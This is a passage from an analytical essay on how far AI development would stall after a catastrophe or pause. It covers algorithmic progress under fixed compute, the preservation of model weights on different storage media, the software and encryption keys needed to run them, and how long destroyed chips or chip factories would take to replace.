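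The assumption that only compute matters makes only a small difference to the result. In an appendix, the analysis also includes human researchers, whose numbers keep growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

A catastrophe could stop compute growing altogether. The formula describes where the growth rate of efficiency eventually settles, which in this case is zero. Whitfill and colleagues point out that the rate settles within months when compute is growing very fast. With fixed compute, the decline is much more gradual. If λ and β are both 1 in the second equation, A rises by the same amount every year rather than by the same factor. Starting from a rate of 3 times a year, efficiency would reach 2.1 times its initial level after one year and 6.5 times after five. Without the stall, it would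 have reached 3 times and 243 times. Ideas would keep accumulating on a fixed stock of chips, but slowly after the first year or two.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

In the equations above, a better method helps training runs of every size equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the most important methods have helped large training runs far more than small ones.

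Researchers began with a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and removed its modern components one at a time to see how much more compute it needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so their benefits partly overlap.

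The researchers then trained Transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extending these trends to a large training run of 2023, they estimate that the switch to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data cut it by a further factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain since 2012, measured in orders of magnitude. The total gain is about 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023, but it might be only 20-fold for a training run of 10^16 operations, about a millionth of the size.

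If this is right, much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries came from applying more compute to a few old ones. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate how this can mislead with a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same improvement, which makes them twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every size. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. This kind of progress stops when compute stops growing, even if researchers all keep working.

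The experiments used very small models, and Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues had also looked in data on past models for methods that become more valuable with scale, and found the effect negligible. But new methods and large training runs tend to arrive together in past data, which makes their effects hard to separate, so even a small controlled comparison is better suited to this question. Scale seems likely to matter a lot for some methods, though the figure of 88 per cent could easily be wrong.

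An extreme version of this idea leads to an unusual kind of overhang. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. If researchers raise A to 400 during a chip shortage, capability stays at 10,000 because T is still 100. When T later rises to 400, capability jumps to 160,000, compared with 40,000 if the methods had stayed the same. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that people short of compute would have little reason to look for such methods and no way to check that they worked.

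### How much compute inventors have needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pretraining innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. For each innovation, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, estimated the total number of operations in the original experiments and the speed of the hardware.

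About half of the 36 ideas would have been possible with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, and about half would have been possible on eight H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023. Nine needed almost no operations, mostly because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result and so don't require training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a large cluster for a short time. For example, researchers tested a method for spreading training across many chips on hardware about as fast as 480 H100s.

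Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' findings, despite the apparent contradiction, because inventing a method can take little compute even when learning its full value takes a lot. The Transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight chips, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of the Transformer's value appeared only as other people trained much larger models over the next six years.

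Algorithmic innovations are also taking more computation to develop. Among those that needed a significant number of operations, the number of operations has grown about 2.5 times a year. Of the eight innovations in Barnett's table that date from 2024, seven used more than 6 × 10^22 operations, over a thousand times as many as the Transformer. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s. A developer left with eight chips after a disaster in 2028 could probably make far fewer than half of the discoveries it would otherwise have made.

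Developing each method took even more compute than Barnett counts, because he includes only the experiments in the paper that introduced it. He leaves out most failed ideas and later tests at larger scale. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to use them sparingly, so they could have managed with less compute.

### Whether scarcity makes researchers more efficient

A compute shortage would change what researchers look for, as well as how much they can do. Barnett expects they would run smaller experiments, abandon unpromising ones sooner and favour methods that suit small models. In a discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one participant notes that techniques for large models often do worse on small models than older techniques do. Few people have tried hard to improve small training runs, so compute may look more essential in the historical record than it is.

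Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold per year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so progress on small models can be fast when people work on it. But the people doing that work could borrow from an industry that was testing methods at every scale.

Chinese developers offer a better test, because many of them have had far fewer chips than their American rivals. DeepSeek has worked under US export controls, and Barnett attributes 5 of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 to the company itself. He warns that the true share may be lower, because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek still used substantial computing power to develop its methods. Its experiments on one method for reducing a model's memory use took 1.56 × 10^23 operations, nearly 4,000 times as many as the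 original Transformer experiments.

MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with less compute than the leading American companies, could in principle save compute by copying what those companies discover. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that the two developers still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. It also argues that borrowed ideas are unlikely to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Both developers would have good reason to cut back on experiments if clever researchers could easily do without them, so their heavy use of experiments suggests that experiments are hard to replace.

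After a worldwide catastrophe, developers would have no richer developer to copy, so even these examples may be too encouraging. Scarcity would probably produce good methods for small models but fewer of the methods that matter most in a frontier run. Better small models would be very useful to people with few chips, but they would contribute less to a jump in capabilities once large training runs resumed.

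### Losing researchers as well as chips

A chosen pause can leave research teams in place, whereas a catastrophe may kill researchers, scatter them or force them into other work. Some of these losses last longer than others. A government that drafts engineers to run military computers can release them later with most of their skills intact. If a company collapses and its staff disperse, each person may remember only part of how its models were made. Frontier developers keep many of their methods secret, so some of those methods could be lost along with the people who knew them.

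Whitfill and colleagues, in the version of their model that includes researchers, cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour about two thirds of the weight in producing new methods and compute one third. If λ is 1, losing half the researchers would cut the pace of discovery by 37 per cent, while losing half the experimental compute would cut it by 20 per cent. On these numbers, a disaster that dispersed the staff but spared the data centres would slow algorithmic progress more than one that destroyed the data centres but kept the staff together.

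That formula lets plentiful chips make up for missing people, which can be true only up to a point. If every experiment needs both, whichever is scarcer limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far one can replace the other was inconclusive. Either way, the estimate comes from a growing company, so it is weak evidence about one that has just lost half its staff.

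AI systems could do some of the missing work if the models survive. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI assistance would make progress accelerate with no increase in researchers or chips, which is close to the situation after a loss of chip factories. They find that this would require each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9 per cent, based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers that they think overstates the benefit. At that rate, AI assistance would slow the decline in progress without reversing it, although they expect this figure to rise.

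AI assistants also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. When METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small model, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

### How much progress would continue

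The table gives rough estimates for the three reference cases of what happens if research inputs, meaning researchers and their compute, stop growing or suddenly fall. Cunningham and colleagues assume that these inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year. That makes λ equal to β in the equation for A, with research inputs in place of E. The true values of λ and β are uncertain, so the table gives ranges. The lower figure in each range is for λ and β both equal to 1, and the higher figure is for both equal to one half.

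| Research inputs after the catastrophe | Progress in the first year, in years of normal progress | Progress over five years, in years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| Keep tripling every year | 1 | 5 |
| Stay at their starting level | 0.7 to 0.8 | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Fall by half and stay there | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| Fall to a quarter and stay there | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.8 to 1.6 |

These results are in years of normal progress, so they don't depend on which estimate of the normal rate is right. If the normal rate is a threefold gain each year, five years with constant inputs bring a gain of 6.5 to 14 times. If it is tenfold, as Epoch AI estimates, they bring a gain of 50 to 250 times. Help from AI at the 9 per cent level would raise the five-year range for constant inputs to between 2.6 and 3.3 years of normal progress. If new methods mainly help larger training runs, all these figures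 are too high for a developer whose compute isn't growing.

After a factory loss, developers would keep most of their staff and installed chips, so it is reasonable to assume that research inputs would stay constant. Over five years, developers could make between a third and a half of the normal algorithmic progress. They could also try each method in training runs as large as any before the disaster, so the only benefits they couldn't test would be those that appear on larger clusters.

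The effects of a halt without destruction could vary widely with its cause. In a pandemic, researchers who stayed healthy and could reach their machines from home might also make a third to a half of normal progress. An economic collapse that cut research inputs to between a quarter and a half of normal would reduce progress to between 15 and 40 per cent of normal. With frontier training stopped, nobody could confirm the new methods at full size. But the clusters would still exist, and a team with the money to run them could test many methods at perhaps a tenth of the size of a frontier run. Such a halt is therefore the most likely of the three to leave a large stock of promising, partly tested ideas.

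General destruction would probably leave less than a quarter of research inputs. Progress over five years might be anywhere from almost nothing to about 30 per cent of normal, with the low end more likely while urgent repairs take priority. Nearly all the new methods would come from small experiments. Some would fail in a large training run, and developers could not find out which until they had rebuilt a cluster big enough to test them.

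## What stored model weights would preserve

A developer that finds few new methods during a pause may still have its old models. If the weights survive, development can restart from the level of capability reached before the pause.

### The size of a model and the chips it needs

A model with one trillion parameters consists of a trillion stored numbers. At eight bits (one byte) each, they take up one terabyte, which fits on the drive of an ordinary laptop. Rounding the numbers to four bits halves the space but loses some quality. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is one of the largest models with published weights. The company's description, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, so the model takes up 2.8 terabytes at eight bits and 1.4 at four.

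To run a model at a useful speed, an operator has to fit its weights into the fast memory of AI chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s. An operator would probably use 16, or two standard servers, to leave room for the text the model is processing. The computation is modest by comparison. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), because each layer sends a token through a few specialised sub-networks and skips hundreds of others.

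Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Qwen3-Max, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 1.5 × 10^25 operations. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations per second, and a developer might achieve 40 per cent of that in a long training run. At that rate, training the model would take 90 days on about 4,800 H100s. The 16 H100s that can run the model would need about 74 years to train it. A developer starting from nothing would need even more compute, because it would have to repeat some of the earlier experiments.

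### Copies of open and closed models

Whether a model survives depends mostly on how many copies exist and how far apart they are. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. Other companies also adapt and republish open models. In August, for example, NVIDIA (2026) released a compressed version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose final release has 1.7 trillion parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Copies of both models would probably survive in other countries even if a war destroyed every data centre in China.

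Closed models are more vulnerable to loss in a war than open ones, because developers have good reason to guard against theft by keeping few copies of the weights. Developers do not publish how many sites hold them. A commercial model needs a copy wherever it runs, so a popular one is probably stored in several data centres, but an unreleased model might exist at only one or two sites.

Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of a model's weights has an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving. The chance that at least one survives is 27 per cent with three copies and 99.5 per cent with fifty. Real losses would not be independent, since one war can destroy many data centres, but thousands of private downloads would still be harder to destroy than a few company servers.

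An economic collapse would threaten closed models differently. A bankrupt developer's creditors would want to keep weights that had cost so much to produce, but a cloud provider might erase them after months of unpaid bills, before anyone had settled who owned them.

If every closed model disappeared, the loss in capability would be fairly small. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap is 8 points on its capabilities index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It may be larger in practice. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and *How far behind are open models?* concludes from a comparison with private tests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's index, the overall gap is closer to eight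 months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) nevertheless judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two recent open models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind most of Anthropic's revenue growth.

These comparisons leave out unreleased models, which may be further ahead. Losing a year of capability would still be a limited setback compared with a five-year stall. Some capability would remain even if no data centre survived, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. Small models often do better on tests than in real work, so that finding may somewhat overstate their ability.

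### How long storage media keep their data

A stall of about five years is far milder than a setback of a century or more with the power grid down for years. One pessimistic view is that the longer collapse would destroy nearly all digital archives. Solid-state drives (SSDs) would lose their charge, hard disks would seize up, and survivors would eventually have neither readable files nor working machines.

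The table shows how long each medium retains data without power. The SSD figures come from Intel (2012), the tape figure from the Academy Digital Preservation Forum's *Digital Storage Considerations and Devices for Archiving Motion Picture Assets* (2025), and the glass figure from Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026).

| Storage medium | Time it keeps data without power | Readable after five years? |
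|---|---|---|
| Data-centre SSD, fully worn, at 40 °C | 3 months | Probably not |
| Data-centre SSD, one third worn, at 40 °C | 1.3 to 1.5 years | Doubtful |
| Consumer SSD after normal use, at 30 °C | 3.5 to more than 25 years | Depends on wear |
| Magnetic tape in good conditions | 15 to 30 years | Very likely |
| Laser-written glass | More than 10,000 years | Yes |

An SSD stores data as electric charge behind a thin layer of insulation. Each write damages the insulation slightly, so a heavily used drive loses charge faster. Cox (2011), in *JEDEC SSD Endurance Workloads*, sets out the industry's minimum standard for drives that have reached their rated write limit. A consumer drive must keep its data for a year at 30 °C, and a data-centre drive for three months at 40 °C. IBM's *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown* therefore recommends switching data-centre systems back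 on after two months without power. *SSD Data Retention Issue Debunked*, from the storage industry association SNIA, traces some news reports that SSDs could lose data within days to a misreading of older slides by Cox.

Storing finished weights causes little wear on a flash drive, because an operator writes them once and then mostly reads them. *Architectural Techniques for Improving NAND Flash Memory Reliability* (2018) notes that drives holding rarely rewritten data last longer. Drives used during training wear faster because developers repeatedly save the unfinished model to them, so they are a worse place to keep the only copy.

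Cold storage helps only partly. Intel describes two ways that drives lose charge. One depends strongly on temperature, and by Intel's formula, cooling a drive from 40 °C to 25 °C slows this loss about eightfold. The other hardly depends on temperature, and would still limit a fully worn data-centre drive to holding its data for about seven months. Intel tested these drives more than a decade ago, and *Experimental Characterization, Optimization, and Recovery of Data Retention Errors in MLC NAND* (2018) reports that a newer, three-dimensional kind of flash leaks charge faster than the older flat kind.

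An SSD refreshes its own data while it has power, and Intel considers retention effectively unlimited under those conditions. Charge leakage is therefore a danger mainly after general destruction. If only the factories were lost, or development halted without destruction, keeping a few drives running would be enough to preserve the weights.

Hard disks have a service life of three to five years because their moving parts wear out, according to the Academy Digital Preservation Forum. Switching them off reduces wear, but the reading head can then stick to the disk, or the lubricant can dry out. Old disks may therefore need specialist repair, but a stuck disk still holds its data, and a developer with a valuable enough model would pay for the repair.

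Magnetic tape is the biggest omission from pessimistic accounts of weight preservation. IBM sells a 40-terabyte cartridge, and at the writing speed HPE gives for its own cartridges, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 42 minutes. Manufacturers estimate that tape lasts 15 to 30 years, but the Academy Digital Preservation Forum knows of no published study of failure rates in actual use. Its paper reports that two tapes out of 8,000 had to be replaced over four years. IBM recommends storing tape at 16 to 25 °C and moderate humidity, which an unpowered building in a hot climate would not provide. Recent tape drives read only their own generation of cartridge and the one before it, so an archive needs to include a working drive.

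Glass lasts far longer, but TechRadar's *Microsoft's latest glass storage breakthrough promises to hold data for 10,000 years* reports that a plate holding 4.8 terabytes takes more than 18 days to write. A five-year stall would not require such durable storage. In a setback lasting a century, weights stored on the media people use today would mostly be lost, because nobody would be copying them to new media. In a stall of a few years, widely copied weights would almost certainly survive, and closed weights probably would if their developers had kept tape copies in more than one place.

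### Missing software, chips and keys

Readable weights are useless without a program that combines them correctly. Kimi K3 has 93 layers and two mechanisms for relating parts of a text to one another, and the program must apply the right weights at each step. It also needs the model's vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens to convert text to numbers and back.

The software needed to run open models is nearly as widespread as their weights. NVIDIA lists two packages that can run DeepSeek V4 Pro, Transformers and vLLM, and both are free to download. A closed model may depend on software that exists only inside one company. Engineers with the weights and a detailed description of the model's design could write a replacement, but if the description was lost and the people who knew the design had scattered, writing one might take months of guesswork.

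The same NVIDIA page lists four supported types of AI chip, the oldest from 2020. Engineers can adapt the software to other AI chips, if any survive. Ordinary processors with enough memory could also run the model, though far too slowly to replace a data centre.

If a developer encrypts its weights to prevent theft and then loses the keys, no amount of engineering will recover the weights. The Academy Digital Preservation Forum reports that many film archivists are wary of extra encryption because someone has to look after the keys for as long as the archive lasts. Frontier AI developers have more to fear from theft than film studios do, so they are less likely to give up encryption. If only a few employees can unlock the weights, a disaster that kills or scatters those employees could make even an intact copy unusable.

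### Many copies and new training data

A restored model can do a great deal of work at once because the cluster that trained it can run many copies, which is hardware overhang in the older sense. The 4,800 chips in the Qwen3-Max example would form 300 groups of 16, each able to run the whole model. If each group handled 50 tasks at a time, a modest number assumed for illustration, the cluster could work on 15,000 tasks simultaneously.

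The overhang would be more AI labour at a familiar level of capability. After a factory loss, operators would have kept running the models throughout the shortage, so its end would not cause a sudden jump in the number of copies. After an economic collapse, idle data centres could restart quickly, and the number of running copies might jump. General destruction would leave fewer machines to run the models on.

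Surviving models could also help train new ones. *DeepSeek V4*, an independent technical summary, describes how DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens of text, then used a set of specialist models to teach it further. A developer that still had such models could reuse them, which would be especially useful if a disaster had dispersed the people who write exercises and grade answers for AI companies.

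Models are less necessary for replacing ordinary text. At about four bytes per token, 33 trillion tokens take up roughly 130 terabytes, so a developer could keep the entire training set on four tapes. A developer that had lost the text could have a surviving model write a new set, but this would be much more expensive than storing the original. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so writing 33 trillion tokens with Kimi K3 would take about 7 × 10^24 operations, nearly half the estimated compute for training Qwen3-Max. The new text would also repeat the old model's mistakes.

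### Surviving models as researchers

Some forecasts give AI models a much larger role in research. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) notes that frontier developers had only a few hundred people working on software research, and suggests that if AI could do their jobs, the workforce could quickly grow to the equivalent of millions. It cites estimates that progress would initially be 2 to 20 times faster, but calls them very speculative. The time needed for experiments and training would limit the gain.

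If models capable of all this survived a catastrophe, the stall might end very differently. But Cunningham and colleagues' productivity estimate and METR's experiment with AI agents suggest that current models can do only part of the work.

Models do better when they can check their own work with little time or compute. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. This is skilled technical work by a model whose weights anyone can download. But an attack can be tested within minutes, while testing a new training method may require a large training run, so thousands of copies of a model could propose methods faster than a damaged industry could test them.

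Surviving models would probably be most valuable where skilled people had become scarce. They contain much of what has been published about AI research, so they could help a new team learn unfamiliar methods, and could write software for whatever chips the team had. They would contain less information about a company's secret methods, unless its staff had trained them on internal documents. A model could therefore preserve some of a scattered team's knowledge, including some of its safety knowledge, but could not fully replace the team.

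### Getting past the old frontier

Old weights save little of the compute needed to train a better model. Suppose the old frontier model took one unit of compute to train and a clearly better successor takes ten. A developer that had lost the old weights and chose to rebuild the old model first would use 11 units, while one that still had them would use 10, or about 9 per cent less. The time saved matters more at first, because customers and researchers could use the old model within days instead of waiting months for a new training run.

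A developer could improve the old model without a full training run. Forethought estimates that the main run for a frontier model takes about three months, and that later adjustments take much less time. If researchers had found better ways to make these adjustments during the stall, they could apply them to the surviving weights soon after the restart. Letting the model work longer on each problem would also help. Capability might then quickly rise above its old level, but the gains would come from the new methods and extra compute, and they would run out sooner than those from a larger model.

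A developer that restored the weights after five years in storage would have the same model as before, and would still need a large cluster to train a better one.

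## Losing chips compared with losing chip factories

How soon developers could build such a cluster depends on whether the catastrophe destroyed chips or the factories that make them. A war that wrecks data centres reduces the number of installed chips once, but one that wrecks chip factories takes away the new chips that would have been added in every later year. At recent growth rates, most of the chips that data centres will hold in two years have not been made yet.

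### Replacing lost chips while production continues

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected the world's stock of AI chips for the AI 2027 scenario in H100-equivalents, a unit that measures each chip's processing power relative to an H100. It projected 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027, with factories making 25 million in 2026 and 60 million in 2027. The starting figure was about right, since *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports a count of more than 15 million in January 2026, covering five large chip designers.

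Suppose a disaster at the end of 2025 destroyed 90 per cent of these chips but left the factories, power grid and customers as they were. The remaining 1.8 million plus a year's production would bring the stock to 26.8 million at the end of 2026, the level forecast for the middle of that year. By the end of 2027 the stock would be 86.8 million, only about two months behind schedule. If instead every chip survived but the factories made nothing for two years, the stock at the end of 2027 would still be 18 million, two years behind schedule.

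The same calculation works for any growth rate. Let the stock start at 1 and grow by a factor of r each year if nothing goes wrong. If a disaster destroys a fraction f of it and production carries on as planned, the stock after t years is r^t − f. The delay d is how long ago the original plan would have reached that level:

r^(t − d) = r^t − f

If the fabs stop and every chip survives, the stock stays at 1. Losing chips is therefore worse at first, and losing fabs becomes worse once r^t exceeds 1 + f. The table gives the results for a loss of 90 per cent.

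| Normal growth of the stock | Delay one year after losing 90 per cent of chips | Delay after two years | Delay after five years | Time until losing all production would have been worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 4 months | 1 month | About a day | 7 months |
| 2.25 times a year | 8 months | 3 months | 1 week | 9 months |
| 1.25 times a year | 5.7 years | 3.8 years | 1.6 years | 2.9 years |

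Five years without production would cause a delay of five years in every row, assuming the factories then restarted at their old output.

Recent growth puts the world near the top two rows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the global stock tripled in 2025. According to Epoch AI, new capacity sold each quarter grew about 6 times in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, expects growth in the stock to fall to 1.25 times a year by 2031, mainly because the supply of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits is limited. If so, chips destroyed in the 2030s would take much longer to replace than chips destroyed now. A halt in production would also matter less, because after five years the world would have a third of the chips it would otherwise have had, compared with less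 than half a per cent if the stock were tripling every year.

The two kinds of loss also lead to different restarts. If the stock of chips normally triples each year and a disaster destroys 90 per cent of it, the stock grows from 0.1 to 2.1 times its pre-disaster size in the first year, a 21-fold increase. Compute would then grow about as fast as critics of a chosen pause expect. Most of that growth is only recovery, though, and the stock never overtakes its original path. After a loss of fabs, compute stays flat until production returns and then probably grows no faster than before.

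Developers would not notice the loss of production immediately. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that suppliers have delivered, and some of those are not yet installed in a data centre. Installed compute could therefore keep rising for some months after the last shipment.

### A 2026 model of the delays

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, the 2026 model of military strikes on AI infrastructure, reaches a similar result in far more detail. It calculates how much later a country would have the effective compute needed for a milestone, such as an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, or superintelligence. It takes global compute growth from Dean's forecast and divides the total between countries using Epoch AI's data on clusters and frontier models. China's share starts at about 14 per cent and falls to 9 per cent, on the assumption that the United States partly closes the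 routes by which Chinese companies get American chips.

The model uses the AI Futures Project's account of software progress, in which more compute speeds up algorithmic improvement, so losing compute also slows the discovery of better methods. The returns to compute diminish, so losing the first chips slows a country's research less than losing the last ones. Gan assumes that research speed scales with the square root of compute, which means a developer that loses half its compute does research at 71 per cent of its old speed, and one that loses 99 per cent works at 10 per cent.

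Destroying between 50 and 90 percent of existing compute delays progress very little, because new chips soon make up the loss. The longest delay from losing the chip supply chain is nearly ten times as long, and it occurs when the loss comes early. Once developers are close to very capable systems, they have already installed most of the chips they need, so losing future production matters less.

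Losing chips and factories together raises the peak delay only a little, but it keeps the delay long even when the loss comes late. Developers with few surviving chips depend more on new ones. The delay grows considerably if a country also keeps losing 90 per cent of its new compute every month. Even so, in every scenario, a loss in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by three years at most. The overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years.

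*Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise expects sabotage to slow AI progress rather than stop it for good. It argues that accumulating improvements in algorithms, hardware and methods for training across many sites would eventually let developers pass the old frontier without large data centres. This is reasonable for a conflict that spares most of the world's technology industry, but less convincing after a loss of chip factories, because it relies partly on continued progress in hardware.

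### Pooling the chips that survive

A government could offset much of the damage by giving the surviving compute to one developer. In one version of the strike model, the leading company receives 90% of the country's surviving compute and 90% of any compute installed later, and uses all of it for research and development. This nearly cancels the delay from losing both existing chips and the supply of new ones. If the country has lost only the supply of new chips, the leading developer may end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

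Pooling has such a large effect because the leading developer normally controls only a small part of total compute. Dean expected the leading developer's share of the world's AI compute to reach 20 per cent by the end of 2027. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its leading developer has 20. The strike model assumes serving customers takes 37 per cent of the developer's compute, which leaves 12.6 units for research and development. If a disaster destroys 80 of the 100 units, pooling gives the developer 18 of the remaining 20, which is over 40 per cent more research compute than it had before the disaster.

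If the factories were lost but all 100 units survived, the developer would have 90, about seven times its old research budget. Dean puts growth in the leading company's compute at 3.4 times a year, so pooling would equal about 19 months of normal growth. Frontier progress might even speed up at the start of such a shortage. But a government that pooled its chips would have no reserve left, and the developer would get no further increase until new chips arrived.

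Pooling chips would be practical because a government would have few companies to deal with. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025. Using the chips as one machine would be harder, because a single large training run needs very fast connections between its chips. Scattered clusters could still run separate experiments and copies of existing models. The chips' other users would lose their service, and the developer would lose customer revenue. A government at war might accept these losses, but one dealing with an economic collapse probably could not sustain them for long.

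### Assumptions that favour short delays

Above all, the strike model assumes that the rest of the economy keeps working. Replacement chips are useful only if ships can deliver them, builders can put up new data centres and power companies can connect those centres to the grid. A country might still manage this after a limited attack, but after widespread destruction more urgent repairs would come first.

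The model also assumes that the country keeps to its original building schedule whatever the cost. Its author accepts that investors and insurers would be wary of data centres that an enemy might bomb, and that the government would have to decide whether to pay for them instead. Building would take longer if the government had run out of money.

Better algorithms are much of the reason the delays are short. The conclusion that nobody can hold back superintelligence indefinitely depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research so quickly that developers need less and less hardware. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for recent AI models suggests that such an explosion had not yet begun. The model also assumes that a better method helps training runs of every size equally, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable methods had helped mainly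 in large runs. If they are right, a country with few chips would get less from its algorithms than the model implies.

The model counts only lost compute. A catastrophe that also killed researchers or erased closed weights would cause delays that do not appear in its results.

Growth could be faster or slower than forecast. In Dean's figures, the stock of chips slightly more than doubles in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that it tripled. Faster growth makes lost chips easier to replace. But Dean expected limits on silicon wafer production to slow growth in chip output after 2027, from about 1.65 times a year to 1.25.

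On balance, these assumptions make the one-to-five-year estimate too short for most catastrophes. It fits a rich country that has lost chips or suppliers but otherwise functions normally. After general destruction, it is closer to a minimum. If factories are lost, the delay depends mainly on how long they take to rebuild.

### Intact chips that cannot run

Many chips would survive a catastrophe without being usable, most obviously because they would lack electricity. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips in Epoch AI's database would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Servers, cooling and other equipment roughly double the power that a data centre needs, so running all these chips would take more than 20 gigawatts. Backup generators could cover a short blackout, but they need fuel that a damaged country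 would want for other purposes.

A partial power shortage would reduce compute by a smaller share than it reduced power, because operators would presumably switch off their oldest, least efficient chips first. In Dean's forecast, the data-centre power needed for each H100-equivalent falls from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 0.55 in 2027.

Losing power probably does little harm to the chips themselves. Unlike the flash drives that may hold a model's weights, processors have no stored charge that could leak away. If cooling failed, servers would normally shut themselves down before the heat destroyed them. The surrounding equipment is more fragile. In an abandoned building, a liquid cooling system might leak, corrode or freeze, and damp could damage circuit boards. A data centre that operators closed carefully might therefore restart within weeks, while one abandoned in a hurry could need months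 of repairs.

Network damage affects training more than running existing models, because a broken network can stop a whole training run, while small groups of chips could still run separate copies of a finished model. Users elsewhere would still lose access if the data centre's outside connections failed.

A high-altitude nuclear explosion can produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that might ruin electronics over a very wide area. It is highly uncertain how many AI chips such a pulse would destroy. Metal racks and buildings may partly shield them, but long power lines tend to collect the surge and carry it into the equipment they supply. Even if most chips survived, damage to large transformers could leave them without power for a long time.

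### How quickly chips wear out

Large clusters break down often even in good conditions. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* puts the failure rate of an H100 at about one per 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years of continuous use. At that rate, something fails about every three hours in a cluster of 16,384 chips. Meta saw nearly the same rate when it trained Llama 3 on a cluster of that size, and the two figures may well come from the same run. DatacenterDynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3-related interruptions to Llama 3* describes 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty chips caused 148, their high-bandwidth memory 72, and network switches and cables 35.

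Most interruptions to a training run do not destroy a chip. Engineers can often restart the chip or replace another part. They also save the unfinished model regularly, so when something fails they lose only the work done since the last save. Epoch AI concludes that failures will not limit the size of training runs, but this conclusion assumes a staffed data centre with spare parts.

At Epoch AI's failure rate, the 4,800 chips in the earlier Qwen3-Max example would have a failure about every ten hours. Without engineers to respond, the training run would soon stop. A group of 16 chips running a finished model would go about four months between failures, and each failure would stop only that group. A data centre that had lost most of its staff might therefore still run old models long after it could no longer train new ones.

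In a long stall, permanent failures matter more than interruptions, but the evidence on them is thin. If every chip and memory fault in Meta's run had been permanent, the cluster would have lost about 9 per cent of its chips in a year. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an unsigned compilation and so a weak source, estimates 4 per cent. It cites a study of 608 H100s over 146 days that found eight cases of a chip no longer being able to replace faulty rows of memory with spare ones. That kind of failure alone comes to 3.3 per cent a year.

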